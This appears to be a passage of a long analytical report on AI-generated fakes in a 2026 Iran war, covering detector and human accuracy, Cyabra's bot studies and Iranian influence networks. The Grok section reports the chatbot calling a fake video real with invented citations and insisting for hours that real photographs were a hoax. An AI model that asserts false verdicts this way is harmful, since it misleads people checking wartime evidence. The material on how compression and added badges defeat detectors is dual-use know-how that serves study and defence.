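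The timing made the delay more harmful. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, said in CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when accounts are still in dispute. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, said in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that his team could still work without recent images, but had to qualify its findings until it could confirm them visually.

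On 4 April, after the Times had published its count, Planet made its hold on images indefinite at the request of the US government and backdated it to 8 March. It said it would release images case by case. Planet said it was concerned that adversaries could use the images to target allied personnel and civilians. Lair accepted that reason for a two-week delay but doubted that it justified an indefinite one.

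Investigators found other sources, including the French company Airbus and the less detailed pictures from the European Copernicus satellites. The Washington Post also used satellite images that Iran had released of more than a hundred strikes on bases. Its reporters laid the Iranian images over older Planet pictures and recent Copernicus ones and concluded that they appeared genuine. With these and other images, the reporters identified 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites. A checker who dismissed every satellite picture from an Iranian source after the Tehran Times case would have missed good evidence.

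### How accurate detectors are

Detectors quickly rate any file, with or without a watermark. DW reports that ImageWhisperer rated a picture of burning oil fields in Qatar as likely AI-generated with 73% confidence, but warns that such tools are known to flag real images as AI-generated. The picture also had Gemini's logo in the corner, which was enough to identify it without the detector.

Detectors have done poorly in recent tests on video. Liu and colleagues assembled 10,000 clips, about 70% of them fake. More than half of the source videos showed subjects such as crime, disasters, surveillance and war. They compressed the clips one to twenty times to imitate reposting on platforms such as X, TikTok and WhatsApp, then ran 18 detectors on them. When each detector was set to flag no more than 1% of real videos, the best one, WaveRep, caught 14% of the fakes.

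Compression is a large part of the problem. WaveRep looks for faint, fine-grained traces that generators leave in a picture, but platforms discard such detail to make files smaller. Before any compression, it gave a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real video 93% of the time. After five rounds of compression, it did little better than chance. A detector might therefore recognise the original of a viral fake but miss the copy that most people saw.

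D3, a detector that examines how a video changes from frame to frame, handled compression better, but at its normal setting it wrongly flagged 44% of the real videos while catching 74% of the fakes. Its false alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher on real footage with camera effects, such as a lens refocusing or grain in low light, than on other real footage. These effects are common in phone videos, particularly of a missile attack at night. Detectors built on models that interpret both images and text were weaker on fakes showing war, crime, disasters or similar scenes. Ivy-xDetector, one of the best of them, had a detection rate only about a third as high on such fakes.

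Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, obtained similar results with a different design. They gave nine video generators the first frame and a description of each of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events. The generators produced 16,056 fakes. In earlier public tests, seven established detectors had rated a fake video as more likely to be AI-generated than a real one 68% to 99% of the time. On the new clips, they averaged 44% to 57%, depending on the generator.

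The researchers also imitated what happens to a clip as it circulates by compressing it, halving its resolution, lowering its frame rate and adding an invented news badge. Models trained specifically to detect fakes then caught 1.4% of them, down from 46%. Adding the badge to clips that had only been compressed lowered detection from 30% to 14%, even though the badge changed nothing in the scene.

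Neither study included Google's Veo among its generators, and both tested detectors on video, so their percentages cannot be applied directly to ImageWhisperer or to the fakes of March 2026. They do show that a detector's high score on a clean test set is weak evidence of how well it will perform on reposted war footage.

### How accurate human viewers are

People who judge by eye do, at best, somewhat better than chance. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people without professional experience of AI or video production watched 36 clips, half of them real, and were right 60% of the time. The clips showed film scenes, historical subjects and landscapes. The two studies of detectors also tested people, using material closer to war footage.

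| Study | Viewers | Clips | Fakes recognised | Real clips recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 untrained viewers | 18 fake, 18 real | 57% | 64% |
| Liang and colleagues | 20 reviewers | over 16,000 fake, plus real ones | 60% | 72% |
| Liu and colleagues | 212 students, 13 AI specialists | 12 fake, 10 real | 45% | 67% |

Detection rates varied widely between generators. Viewers in the first study recognised 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. Liang and colleagues' reviewers labelled as generated 76% of the clips from OmniWeaving, a free model, and 41% of those from Seedance 2.0, a commercial one. For 633 of the fakes, five reviewers in a row accepted the clip as real.

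Expertise made no obvious difference in Liu and colleagues' survey. AI specialists were right 52% of the time and students 55%, but 13 specialists and 22 clips are too few for a firm conclusion. Mistakes about real footage were common in all three studies. Liang and colleagues' reviewers judged real clips to be AI-generated 23% of the time and were uncertain another 5% of the time.

The first two studies in the table removed the sound, and the third tested only visual evidence. Their results therefore describe what people can tell by looking, roughly as someone scrolling past a clip on X would. Fact-checkers should do better, because they can look up the account that posted a clip, search for earlier copies and find out whether the event happened.

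### Grok as a checker

Many X users asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether a picture was real. It sometimes identified fake images as real and real ones as fake. TechBriefly reports that BBC Verify found Grok had identified an AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv as real, citing Newsweek and Reuters. An apparent reference to a news agency can make an answer more persuasive, so the mistake probably did more harm than giving no answer would have.

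Grok also rejected authentic evidence. After the attack that killed at least 168 people at a school in Minab, Iran, users asked Grok about a photograph of the destruction published by the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and others, and it replied that the image was old. According to VerificaRTVE, Grok maintained this for hours, called the media reports a hoax and accepted unsupported messages from disinformation accounts. EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026), a summary of work by European fact-checkers, adds that Grok said real footage of the school came from Pakistan or Afghanistan. Grok also mistook a 2024 missile strike in Lebanon for a traditional festival in Spain.

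These individual cases don't establish how often Grok was wrong. Hagin told Tuquero that chatbots' accuracy depends on how good and how recent their data are, and on how someone phrases the question. In the first hours after a strike, chatbots can find little reliable text, and false posts may outnumber correct ones.

A chatbot can still be useful for the narrower task of checking a picture for SynthID. When a checker asks Gemini to do this, Google's software looks for a specific signal. If the checker asks instead whether the picture looks real, the model has to judge the content. Liang and colleagues tested ten general-purpose models on that second task, using their crisis videos. A Gemini model did best, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on fakes and on real clips) of about 63%.

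### Why a good detector can produce a bad count

Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real files, which is far better than any result in the two studies. A researcher runs it on 1,000 files from the war, of which 100 are fake. It flags 95 of the fakes and 45 of the 900 real files. Of the 140 flags, 95 are right, or about 68%.

If 500 of the 1,000 files are fake, the same detector flags 475 fakes and 25 real files, so 95% of its flags are correct. If only 20 are fake, it flags 19 fakes and 49 real files, so 28% are correct. In general, the share of flags that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *s* is the share of fakes the detector catches, *f* is the share of real files it wrongly flags, and *p* is the share of all files that are fake. The result depends heavily on *p*, which nobody knows for the war as a whole.

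For a count of fakes, the number of files flagged matters as well as the share of those flags that are correct. In the example with 100 fakes, a researcher who trusted the detector would report 140, which is 40% too many. With 500 fakes, the total would be right, but only because the detector wrongly flags 25 real files and misses 25 fakes.

The tested detectors would do much worse. If 100 of 1,000 files were fake, D3 at its normal setting would flag about 469 videos, of which 74 would be fake and 395 real. WaveRep, set to flag 1% of real videos, would catch about 14 fakes and wrongly flag nine real ones, for a total of 23. Two researchers using these detectors on the same files could publish totals that differ by a factor of twenty, with neither close to the true count of 100.

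### What ends up on a list of confirmed fakes

A careful team requires firm proof, such as a watermark, an admission by the maker or an original that someone altered. This avoids most false positives but leaves out convincing fakes without such proof, so the total is a minimum. A team that relies on a detector alone will catch some of those fakes but also list real images, so its total could be too high or too low. Using a detector to find suspected fakes and other methods to confirm them is a sensible compromise, although it still misses fakes that nobody suspected.

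The need for proof also makes viral fakes more likely to be counted. Fact-checkers concentrate on viral posts, which also have more viewers who might recognise the place or remember the original. A clip with 200 views may never reach anyone who checks it.

Crude fakes are easier to confirm at every stage. Suppose OmniWeaving and Seedance 2.0 had each supplied 100 clips, and a team identified fakes at the same rates as Liang and colleagues' reviewers. Its list would contain about 76 clips from OmniWeaving and 41 from Seedance, and a reader would wrongly conclude that fakers preferred OmniWeaving, the less convincing tool.

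Watermarks are also likely to make lists of confirmed fakes overstate how much of the war's false imagery came from Google's tools. A checker can confirm a picture from Google's generator within minutes by testing for SynthID, Google's watermark, but may never be able to call an equally good picture from a free model more than "probably AI".

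## What Cyabra measured

The claim that most AI-generated videos of the war favoured Iran comes from Cyabra, which published two studies of the conflict in March 2026. Neither study reports what share of all AI-generated war videos favoured Iran. Both contain useful evidence about how such material spread, but some of the figures are inconsistent, and people copying popular clips could explain most of the signs of coordination.

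### The company and its customers

Cyabra was founded in 2017. Its three founders reportedly all served in elite Israeli intelligence units (Ray, 2025, *Cyabra report on Nepal Gen Z protest comes under scrutiny*, Kathmandu Post). The company's software gathers public posts from social media and news sites, sorts real accounts from fake ones and looks for AI-generated text and images. Most customers subscribe for several months to three years. Some government agencies run the software on their own servers, and other customers pay Cyabra's staff to write reports.

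Cyabra's *Prospectus* (2026) lists defence ministries, foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and police forces among the company's users, along with companies protecting their brands. Cyabra (2026) announced with its first-quarter results that South Korea's foreign ministry and NATO are clients. The company also tells investors that it signed a multi-year contract in August with an intelligence agency in the Asia-Pacific region.

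Cyabra dated the first study 9 March, went public on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 27 March by merging with a shell company, and published the second study two days later. It had lost $12.8 million in 2025 and ended that year with $294,000 in cash. A report about a war in the news is good advertising for a company in that position. Cyabra has also received research grants from the Israeli government, which was fighting in the war. These interests make outside checks more important, though they don't show that the figures are wrong.

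### How Cyabra decides that an account is fake

Cyabra's *Glossary* defines a fake account as one that misrepresents its identity, affiliation or purpose, either to deceive others or to take part in coordinated activity. The software cannot directly observe misrepresentation or the purpose behind it. According to the prospectus, it examines hundreds of features of an account's behaviour and labels the account real or fake, with a confidence score. Cyabra's product page *Authenticity & Behavior Analysis* gives "Non-Human Behavior", "Spam Indicators" and "Low Quality Profile" as examples of the signals. A real person with no profile picture who posts the same angry message fifty times a day might trigger all three.

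Cyabra checks its software against a set of accounts that its analysts have labeled by hand. A good score means that the software's labels match the analysts' labels, so if the analysts mistake anonymous users for fake ones, the software can make the same mistake and still score well.

Academic researchers have run into a similar problem. MIT Sloan reports that a team there ran an off-the-shelf program on a public set of labelled Twitter accounts, and it immediately told bots from people with 99% accuracy. The researchers assumed they had made an error, but in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023), they blamed how the accounts had been collected and labelled. The platforms keep their own detection systems secret, so outsiders seldom have anything better to test against.

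There appears to be no independent test of Cyabra's verdicts on accounts in the Iran war. The closest thing is a check of an earlier Cyabra report by Faktisk.no, a Norwegian fact-checking organisation. In August 2025 Cyabra said it had identified 269 fake profiles on X attacking Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, before an election, and gave 12 examples. Faktisk.no's reporters looked into those examples for *Israeli AI firm claims fake profiles targeted Norwegian PM* and found that at least four belonged to real people. One man used his full name and picture, and the reporters found him with a simple Google search. Another used only a first name, but they worked out his address within an hour from pictures he had posted of his neighbourhood.

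Twelve accounts are too few to estimate an error rate, and they were not a random sample. But Cyabra chose them to illustrate its finding, so they should have been among its more reliable identifications. The other eight may be fake, or the reporters may have been unable to identify their owners.

Experts in Nepal had similar doubts about a Cyabra report on the protests there in September 2025. The company judged about 34% of 3,685 X accounts inauthentic, but it did not list those accounts or define "inauthentic" in the report. Ray concluded from the few screenshots that Cyabra might have treated anonymous accounts as fake. Rajib Subba, a cybersecurity researcher and former senior police officer, pointed out that people in Nepal may stay anonymous to protect their jobs or their safety. The same would apply to many Iranians and to people in Gulf states who post about the war.

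False alarms are common in bot detection. Botometer, once a popular tool for finding bots on Twitter, classified about half the members of the US Congress as bots, according to Graphika's *Don't Blame It on the Bots*. Graphika, which also analyses social media for paying clients, has a commercial interest in persuading them that counting bots is not enough. Eskil Grendahl Sivertsen, who studies influence operations at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, told Faktisk.no that treating anyone who posts more than 50 messages a day as a bot will include many enthusiastic people, while a limit of 1,000 avoids that but misses bots that imitate people well.

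In the Iran war, Cyabra judged 19% of accounts inauthentic, but even a modest rate of false alarms could make the true share much lower. If its software catches 80% of inauthentic accounts and wrongly flags a share *f* of the real ones, the true share is (0.19 − *f*) / (0.80 − *f*). When *f* is 5%, the true share is still about 19%, because the false alarms and the missed fakes nearly cancel out. It falls to 13% when *f* is 10%, and to 6% when *f* is 15%. Cyabra has not published the error rates needed to tell which of these results is closest.

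Faktisk.no repeatedly asked Cyabra for its full list of accounts and an explanation of its method, but received no answer. Ray's article contains no response from the company either. The prospectus warns investors that Cyabra's algorithms "may be flawed" or rest on biased or insufficient data, but this is a standard warning, not an admission about any particular study.

### The study of 9 March

Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) covers X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok from 28 February to 7 March, the first eight days of the war. It reports more than 37,000 "content units" with over 145 million views and over 9.4 million engagements (normally likes, comments and shares). TikTok accounted for most of the views.

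| Platform | Share of views | Approximate views |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 72% | 105 million |
| Facebook | 18% | 26 million |
| X | 9.8% | 14 million |
| Instagram | 0.2% | 0.3 million |

Cyabra judged 19% of accounts inauthentic and reported over 18 million "potential views" for content from fake accounts. It called the activity a coordinated disinformation campaign and assessed it as Iranian.

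Much of the study describes the posts' claims under three headings. The largest group of posts showed Iran hitting Israeli cities and bases, American aircraft carriers, Saudi oil refineries and the Burj Khalifa. Many of the posts about American carriers were in Spanish. In several videos set in Dubai, a fake Western vlogger appeared to film the destruction.

Another group exaggerated Iran's military technology, showing underground bases, huge explosions and a supposed Iranian stealth bomber that looked like the American B-2. Some videos presented women in Iranian uniforms as elite intelligence officers. One TikTok account drew over 12 million views with posts that featured weapons of mass destruction.

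The remaining theme was a response to the American claim to have struck Iranian warplanes. After US Central Command released footage of the strikes on 1 March, accounts circulated videos of Iranians painting the outlines of aircraft on a runway, implying that the Americans had wasted their missiles on decoys. The satellite picture of a painted jet that fact-checkers traced to Google's AI gave the same impression.

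Cyabra also profiled a TikTok account that it considered a leader of the campaign. The account had a Facebook counterpart under the same name and listed its location as Los Angeles, but Cyabra placed it in Iran. After months of inactivity, it began posting as soon as the war started. Its 44 disinformation posts drew 3.3 million views, including 2.9 million for a single video. Several captions appeared to contain prompts for a video generator.

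Those captions are good evidence that AI made the videos, but they only weakly suggest that the account holder meant to deceive anyone. The accounts behind the Tel Aviv clip used similar captions and disclosed using AI. Someone running a secret propaganda operation would have good reason to delete the prompt, although people are often careless. For most of the 37,000 units, Cyabra does not explain how it established that AI was involved.

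### Whether the figures agree

The view figures for the platforms are consistent with one another. TikTok's 105 million views are 72% of 145 million, and Facebook and X together total about 40 million, as the study states. The figures for fake accounts have problems.

If the 18 million potential views are comparable with the 145 million views, fake accounts drew about 12% of the total. The other 88%, some 127 million views, went to posts from accounts that Cyabra had not judged inauthentic. These may include accounts it could not classify, since its glossary allows for such a category. If 19% of the accounts got 12% of the views, the average fake account drew only about 60% as many views as the average other account.

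The two view figures may not be comparable, because Cyabra does not define "potential views" in the study. Analysts often use such terms for estimates based on follower counts. Such an estimate would work badly on TikTok, which shows videos to many people who do not follow the account. For example, the supposed leader of the campaign had 5,664 followers but 3.3 million views.

If Cyabra counted both that account and the TikTok account with over 12 million views as fake, and measured their views in the same way as the 18 million, the two supplied more than 15 million of that total. All the other fake accounts together would have had about 3 million. If Cyabra did not count the larger account as fake, one of the most successful accounts in the study was outside the network of fake accounts on which the story depends.

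The number of fake accounts is also hard to explain. Cyabra's summary of the study refers to "tens of thousands" of inauthentic accounts. If each of the 37,000 units came from a different account, 19% of the accounts would be about 7,000. The real number would be lower because some accounts posted many times. To find even 20,000 inauthentic accounts at a rate of 19%, Cyabra would have had to examine about 105,000 accounts. It may have done so if it included everyone who shared or commented on the posts, but the study, unlike the Nepal report, doesn't give the total number of accounts examined.

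Cyabra also describes the 19% figure in different ways. On a page introducing the study, it refers to "19% of accounts involved in amplifying the campaign", which could mean that 19% of all accounts took part. In a later article about both studies, it says that 19% of the accounts in the "relevant online discourse" were inauthentic. That discourse could include people who argued with the posts or exposed them as fake.

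Cyabra has described the 37,000 units in three ways. The summary of its 9 March study describes them as AI-generated or manipulated material. The body describes them as content that promotes Iran's narrative, which could include an ordinary written post supporting Iran. Cyabra's later article describes them as posts that inauthentic accounts generated and amplified, with over 18 million potential views. But the study gives the same 37,000 units 145 million views and attributes only the 18 million to fake accounts.

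The description in the body is probably the most accurate, because Cyabra elsewhere uses "content" to mean posts and comments, and a comment is not an AI-generated video. If so, an unknown part of the 37,000 was AI-generated and another unknown part came from fake accounts, so the figure cannot be compared with the newspaper's 110 unique items.

Journalists then changed the figures further. J-Wire's *Iran War and AI fuel fake images* (2026), a report from the Israeli news agency TPS-IL, attributes the 145 million views to tens of thousands of "mostly pro-Iranian TikTok accounts" over the first two weeks of the war. The study counted those views over eight days on four platforms, and the tens of thousands of inauthentic accounts it found were spread across all four.

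### The study of 47 accounts

Cyabra's *How Iran Uses AI-Generated Content to Manufacture the Illusion of American Military Failure* (2026) is narrower than the Times count and in some ways better. It examines 47 accounts on TikTok and Facebook that Cyabra judged inauthentic, with activity up to 23 March. Their videos showed long processions of coffins under American flags, soldiers in distress on the battlefield, and children grieving for fathers in the US military. The videos drew a total of over 40 million views, 1.1 million likes and nearly 93,000 shares.

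One account, which had built a following with harmless AI-generated videos of children, switched to the war when it began and gained 17 million views, more than 40% of the total. The other 46 accounts averaged about half a million each.

These 47 accounts had more than twice as many views as Cyabra attributed to all the fake accounts in its earlier study. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and use different definitions. The comparison suggests that the number of fake accounts is a poor guide to their influence, because a few successful accounts can reach more people than thousands of obscure ones.

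Cyabra believes hundreds of the videos came from two or three prompts. Videos of grieving children on dozens of accounts had identical dialogue and staging. Summers had independently noticed the same repetition in clips on the Facebook page Frontline Faith. Such repetition is much better evidence of a common source than a shared opinion or hashtag would be.

### Signs of coordination

People who repost a popular clip without any common direction can leave traces similar to those of a coordinated campaign. A sign of coordination is therefore useful only if ordinary copying would be unlikely to produce it.

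Cyabra's first sign is that thousands of posts repeated the same pro-Iranian narratives. The company had chosen the posts because they promoted pro-Iranian narratives, so they were bound to resemble one another. The groups of recurring hashtags, such as #standwithiran and #prayforiran, may have the same flaw, since Cyabra may have used those hashtags to find the posts. Even if it did not, people use hashtags so that strangers interested in the same subject can find their posts. Two of the hashtags on Cyabra's list, #iranwar and #khamenei, just name the war and the dead supreme leader.

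Reused videos and nearly identical captions are more informative, but they often appear without any central direction. The AI-generated video of missiles over Tel Aviv spread at least partly because people copied it from accounts that had published it as entertainment, and people often copy a caption along with a clip. The order and timing of the posts would be better evidence, but Cyabra reports no test of them. If twenty accounts had uploaded the same new video within a minute, before anyone could have found it elsewhere, copying would be a poor explanation.

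Cyabra gives figures for two bursts of activity on 5 March, with 1,053 posts at 07:00 UTC and 1,191 at 11:00. Spread evenly over eight days, 37,000 posts would come to about 193 an hour, so these hours were five to six times as busy as the average. If people posted independently and at a steady rate, an hour with even 250 posts would be very rare. Cyabra is therefore right that the bursts were not random.

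People post at uneven rates during a war because they sleep, react to the same news, and share what they have just seen. The two bursts, which together contain about 6% of the 37,000 posts, fell at 10:30 in the morning and 2:30 in the afternoon in Tehran, when many people in the Middle East and South Asia are awake. To judge whether the peaks were unusual, a reader would need the number of posts in every other hour of the week and the share of each burst that came from inauthentic accounts.

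In its later article, Cyabra adds that the claim about painted decoys appeared within hours of the American footage. The company considers it unlikely that many people arrived at the same theory independently so quickly. But a few hours is enough time for one person to invent the claim and others to copy it. The false claim that Iran had sunk the USS Abraham Lincoln drew millions of views about as quickly.

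The repeated dialogue in the videos of grieving children is harder to explain by reposting, because these were different videos made to the same pattern. They may have been produced centrally, or people may have copied a successful prompt, which is easy when some accounts publish the prompt in the caption. One account uploaded seven videos within a minute on 15 March, apparently all from the same prompt. This suggests that whoever ran the account scheduled or automated the uploads, but it does not connect that person to anyone else.

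Cyabra uses the term "sleepers" for accounts that suddenly switch from harmless videos to the war. The switch also does not show whether anyone ordered it, or who did. Someone who makes AI videos for money would make the same switch if the war attracted more viewers. Ward (2026), in *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war*, reports for Euronews that some people spread this material for clicks and revenue.

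All these signs would have been more useful if Cyabra had run the same analysis on pro-Israeli posts, or on posts about a football final, and reported how often identical captions and sudden bursts occurred there. Graphika mentions that fans of Korean pop music wrote more than 6 billion tweets in 2019, in volumes that can look like the work of bots. If ordinary enthusiasm produces the same signs, they can't be used to tell a coordinated campaign from many people posting on their own.

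### The best case for Cyabra

Cyabra's strongest defence is that it relies on several signs together, but these signs are not independent. When people copy a popular clip with its caption and hashtags, they produce a repeated narrative, a reused video, a cluster of hashtags and a burst of posts, all from a single cause. If four independent signs were each three times as likely under central direction as under ordinary copying, the four together would be 81 times as likely. Because Cyabra's signs are not independent, their combined evidence may be little stronger than any one sign.

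A better argument is that Iran did use such methods. Tuquero (2026) reported on 23 March that Iran had released AI-generated imagery through state-affiliated channels and used inauthentic accounts to spread favourable messages. Some coordination is therefore likely, and Cyabra may well have found part of it, but it is uncertain how much of the 145 million views coordination explains.

The low share of fake accounts does not refute Cyabra either. Facebook's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, as EU DisinfoLab (2021) quotes it, covers a network that "centrally relies on fake accounts" to mislead people. A few fake accounts could start a campaign that thousands of sincere people carry on. They could also promote other people's posts. In the study of 47 accounts, Cyabra describes inauthentic accounts that flooded videos with comments so that the platform would show the videos to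 more people. These extra views would appear under the account that posted the video, so the 12% could understate what fake accounts achieved.

To establish this, Cyabra would have to show which accounts posted the main clips first, and how many views their comments and shares produced. It has a legitimate reason to keep some details private, because people who run fake accounts could use them to avoid detection. But it could let outside researchers examine the list of accounts in confidence, or publish its software's error rates, without revealing much that would help those people.

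The study of 47 accounts is fairly good evidence that many videos had a common origin. The 9 March study shows that pro-Iranian material drew a very large number of views in eight days, but it does not show that one organisation was behind most of it.

### The claim that most AI-generated war videos were pro-Iranian

Cyabra's study of 9 March covered only pro-Iranian material because that is what the company looked for. On the website of Carahsoft, a company that sells software to governments, Cyabra describes the material as AI-generated content "promoting pro-Iran narratives", together with keywords and hashtags associated with the campaign. The study therefore can't show which side most AI-generated war videos favoured. To find that out, a researcher would have to collect videos without regard to side and then sort them.

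Cyabra's study does not report how much comparable material did not favour Iran, so it cannot establish what share of AI-generated posts was pro-Iranian. Even if all 37,000 units were AI-generated, that share would be 79% if there were another 10,000 AI-generated posts that supported Israel, the United States or neither side, and 27% if there were another 100,000.

A claim about "most videos" is also ambiguous because it could refer to posts, unique videos or views. If one pro-Iranian clip appeared in 300 posts and 50 pro-Israeli clips appeared in one post each, pro-Iranian content would make up 86% of the posts but only 2% of the unique videos. A few successful clips might dominate the views.

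An analyst would also have to decide what counts as pro-Iranian. A fake video of Iranian missiles destroying Tel Aviv makes Iran look powerful, but a supporter of Israel might share it as evidence of Iranian brutality. The videos of grieving children are even more ambiguous. Cyabra argues that they weaken American support for the war, but a viewer could equally see them as a tribute to the soldiers. A careful analysis would include a category for videos with no clear side. It would also have at least two people classify the same videos separately and report how often they disagreed.

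Cyabra does not appear to have published any such analysis. Its later article describes two investigations of the war, neither of which compares the sides. The study of 47 accounts could not have been the source of the figure, because it came out about two weeks after the newspaper's count and examined only accounts that spread anti-American content. Cyabra may have given the Times an unpublished comparison, but independent reporting gives no sample or percentage to support the word "majority".

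The claim may still be true. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, has also gathered evidence on which side the war's falsehoods favoured, and it did not rely on Cyabra's selection of posts.

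## Pro-Iranian message, Iranian origin and profit

By 13 November 2026, NewsGuard had catalogued 169 false claims about the war. According to *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* (Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues, 2026), the claims overwhelmingly favour Iran, but Iranian state media started only a handful of them. Knowing which side a fake favours isn't enough to tell who made it or why.

Three claims about a fake are separate, though commentators often treat them as one: that it favours Iran, that Iran made it or directed someone to make it, and that its maker wanted to help Iran. Anyone can judge a video's message by watching it. To establish that it came from Iran, an investigator needs evidence about the people behind it, because anyone with an AI generator can make a video of a missile strike on Tel Aviv. Iranian origin doesn't establish the maker's motive either, since a contractor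 may make propaganda for the Iranian government only for the fee. Someone in Jakarta who has no contact with that government may make fakes because they sincerely want Iran to win.

People who repost a fake may also have different motives from its maker. The accounts that appear to have first published the clip of missiles over Tel Aviv described it as entertainment. Some of the people who later posted it as real may have wanted to make money or support Iran, and others probably believed it.

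### NewsGuard's evidence

NewsGuard's tracker is better evidence of the fakes' general message than Cyabra's study of 9 March, because NewsGuard records false claims about the war whichever side they favour. European fact-checkers had a similar impression. In a preliminary assessment, EDMO described "countless" AI-generated videos and images from pro-Iran accounts that exaggerated the success of Iran's retaliation.

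But NewsGuard counts false claims, many of which involve no AI. Its entry on the USS Abraham Lincoln concerns a video from June 2025 and a photograph from June 2013. Another entry is the false claim that a genuine video of Netanyahu was AI-generated. The tracker therefore can't be used to measure what share of AI-generated fakes favoured Iran, and Marchl and colleagues give no figure for "overwhelmingly". NewsGuard's analysts also choose which claims to investigate, so the balance partly reflects what they noticed.

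NewsGuard suggests that state media started so few of the claims because American and Israeli bombing had damaged Iran's leadership and infrastructure, including the state broadcaster's headquarters. It adds that Iran has always produced much less disinformation than Russia or China. A simpler explanation is that many people outside the Iranian government made fakes or invented claims that favoured Iran. However, NewsGuard's count of state media claims would miss any that Iranian officials started from an anonymous account they secretly ran.

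An early NewsGuard count looks inconsistent with the "handful". Lahiri reported in Euronews, in *Iran's state media ramps up disinformation campaign as the US-Iran conflict wages*, that NewsGuard had found 18 false war-related claims by Iran since 28 February, compared with five in the two weeks before the war. The likely explanation is that state outlets repeated many claims that others had started. Lahiri adds that the AI-altered images in Iranian outlets often came from outside Iran.

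### Fakes that favoured Israel or the United States

Israeli and American official accounts also used altered media. Netanyahu's office published the video in which he appears to speak Farsi, so its source is known. The White House's AI-generated videos promoted the American side, though few people would mistake them for real footage.

Some anonymous fakes showed American and Israeli success, including the picture of Khamenei dead under rubble and an invented before-and-after view of his compound. The compound image drew more than 375,000 impressions on X, according to a Wired investigation that Lahiri cites. Both pictures seem to favour the attackers, though a mourner might also share them to stir up anger against the attackers. Nobody has published evidence of who made either one.

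Clearer examples come from the 12-day war of June 2025. *Iranian pro-Israel chant video is AI-generated* (Williams, 2025) examined a viral video of young Iranians apparently chanting "we love Israel" in the street. Most fakes of that war showed explosions and combat, while this one invented public support for the enemy. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) investigated a covert network on X that promoted the overthrow of the Iranian government. Its operators timed their activity closely to Israel's airstrikes on Evin Prison in Tehran. Darren Linvill's team at Clemson University had found the first 37 accounts, which posted during the same hours of the day and used the same version of Twitter.

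The imbalance in the 2026 war may partly reflect how many real images each side had. The United States could release genuine footage of its strikes, as Central Command did on 1 March. Supporters of Iran had few authentic images of the victories it announced, some of which had not happened. This gave them more reason to use AI, whether or not Iranian officials asked them to.

### The case for state direction

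The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute focused on national security, makes the boldest claim about origin. Its *Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026) attributes most of the war's AI-generated videos to influence networks linked to the Iranian government, and says Russian and Chinese media and accounts spread them. It gives no count of videos, no list of the networks and no method.

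FDD's examples mostly concern the spread of false claims. Chinese state media shared a claim that Iran had shot down an American F-15, and a pro-China account posted a fake image about the downing of an American refuelling plane. These examples show who found a story useful, but they don't identify who made the videos. FDD also argues that Iran, Russia and China can help one another without close coordination, in which case similar messages are poor evidence that anybody directed them.

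FDD describes all the fakes in the Times count as pro-Iranian. It cites no breakdown of them by side, so it probably merged the count with Cyabra's finding.

Other evidence for state involvement is much firmer. Iran has run inauthentic accounts on Facebook and Twitter since 2010 (Tuquero, 2026). By 2011 it had recruited thousands of people with training in blogging, content production and design. Iranian state media shared an AI-generated picture of a downed F-35 during the June 2025 war. In the 2026 war, Iran's embassy in Austria posted the false picture of a child's bloody schoolbag, and the Tehran Times posted its altered radar image.

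The publishers of these official posts are known for certain, unlike those of most of the war's fakes. But the embassy or the newspaper may have picked up a picture that somebody else made. They are still responsible for presenting it as real, but a researcher who counts the posts as evidence of Iranian production is assuming that Iranians made the pictures, which the posts alone can't prove.

#### Clemson's study of accounts tied to the Revolutionary Guards

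In *From Texas to Tehran*, Murray and Linvill (2026) exposed a network of at least 62 accounts that they linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Some operators wrote in Spanish and posed as people in Texas, California, Venezuela and Chile, while others wrote in English and posed as Scottish, English or Irish. The Jerusalem Post's breakdown adds up to 61 accounts: 47 on X, nine on Instagram and five on Bluesky.

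Much of the evidence comes from information that the platforms attach to accounts. X indicated that five accounts had connected through its "Iran Android App" and ten through its "West Asia Android App". Instagram's data placed eight of the network's nine Instagram accounts in Iran. The data therefore link 13 accounts, about a fifth of the network, directly to Iran. The "West Asia" label is less specific because it covers many countries.

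The researchers linked the rest by their behaviour. The 13 accounts posing as Latin American women posted at nearly identical times and in similar volumes, and all used X's website. Accounts across the network shared the same footage and hashtags. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026) report in *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* that one supposedly British user copied another account's post and accidentally put a Farsi character at the start of a hashtag. A sincere supporter of Scottish independence could easily share a pro-Iranian video, but would be unlikely to make that mistake.

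The network's operators had posted about immigration raids in Minneapolis, Scottish independence and the British royal family. Within 24 hours of the first strikes, they had begun posting Iranian propaganda about the war. A single account might make such a switch to attract viewers, as Cyabra's "sleepers" may have done. But that motive is much less likely to explain why accounts posing as Scots, Irish converts to Islam and Chilean socialists all turned to the same cause at once.

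Linking the accounts to the Revolutionary Guards is less certain than linking them to Iran, because a location or an app label can't show who employs the people running them. Linvill's team knew of earlier Iranian campaigns about Scottish independence, which these accounts resembled. The team's attribution is credible, but outsiders can check the link to Iran more easily than the link to the Guards.

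The study provides little evidence about AI-generated fakes. The operators used stolen or AI-generated profile pictures, and some accounts posted AI-generated images of destroyed American bases. But Murray and Linvill found no sign that a language model had written the posts, and some contained slips typical of people. The X accounts published 59,403 original posts but received only thousands of reposts, and the researchers considered the network's reach relatively limited. The network can't account for much of the hundreds of millions of views that BBC Verify reported.

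#### Whether Iran made most of the fakes

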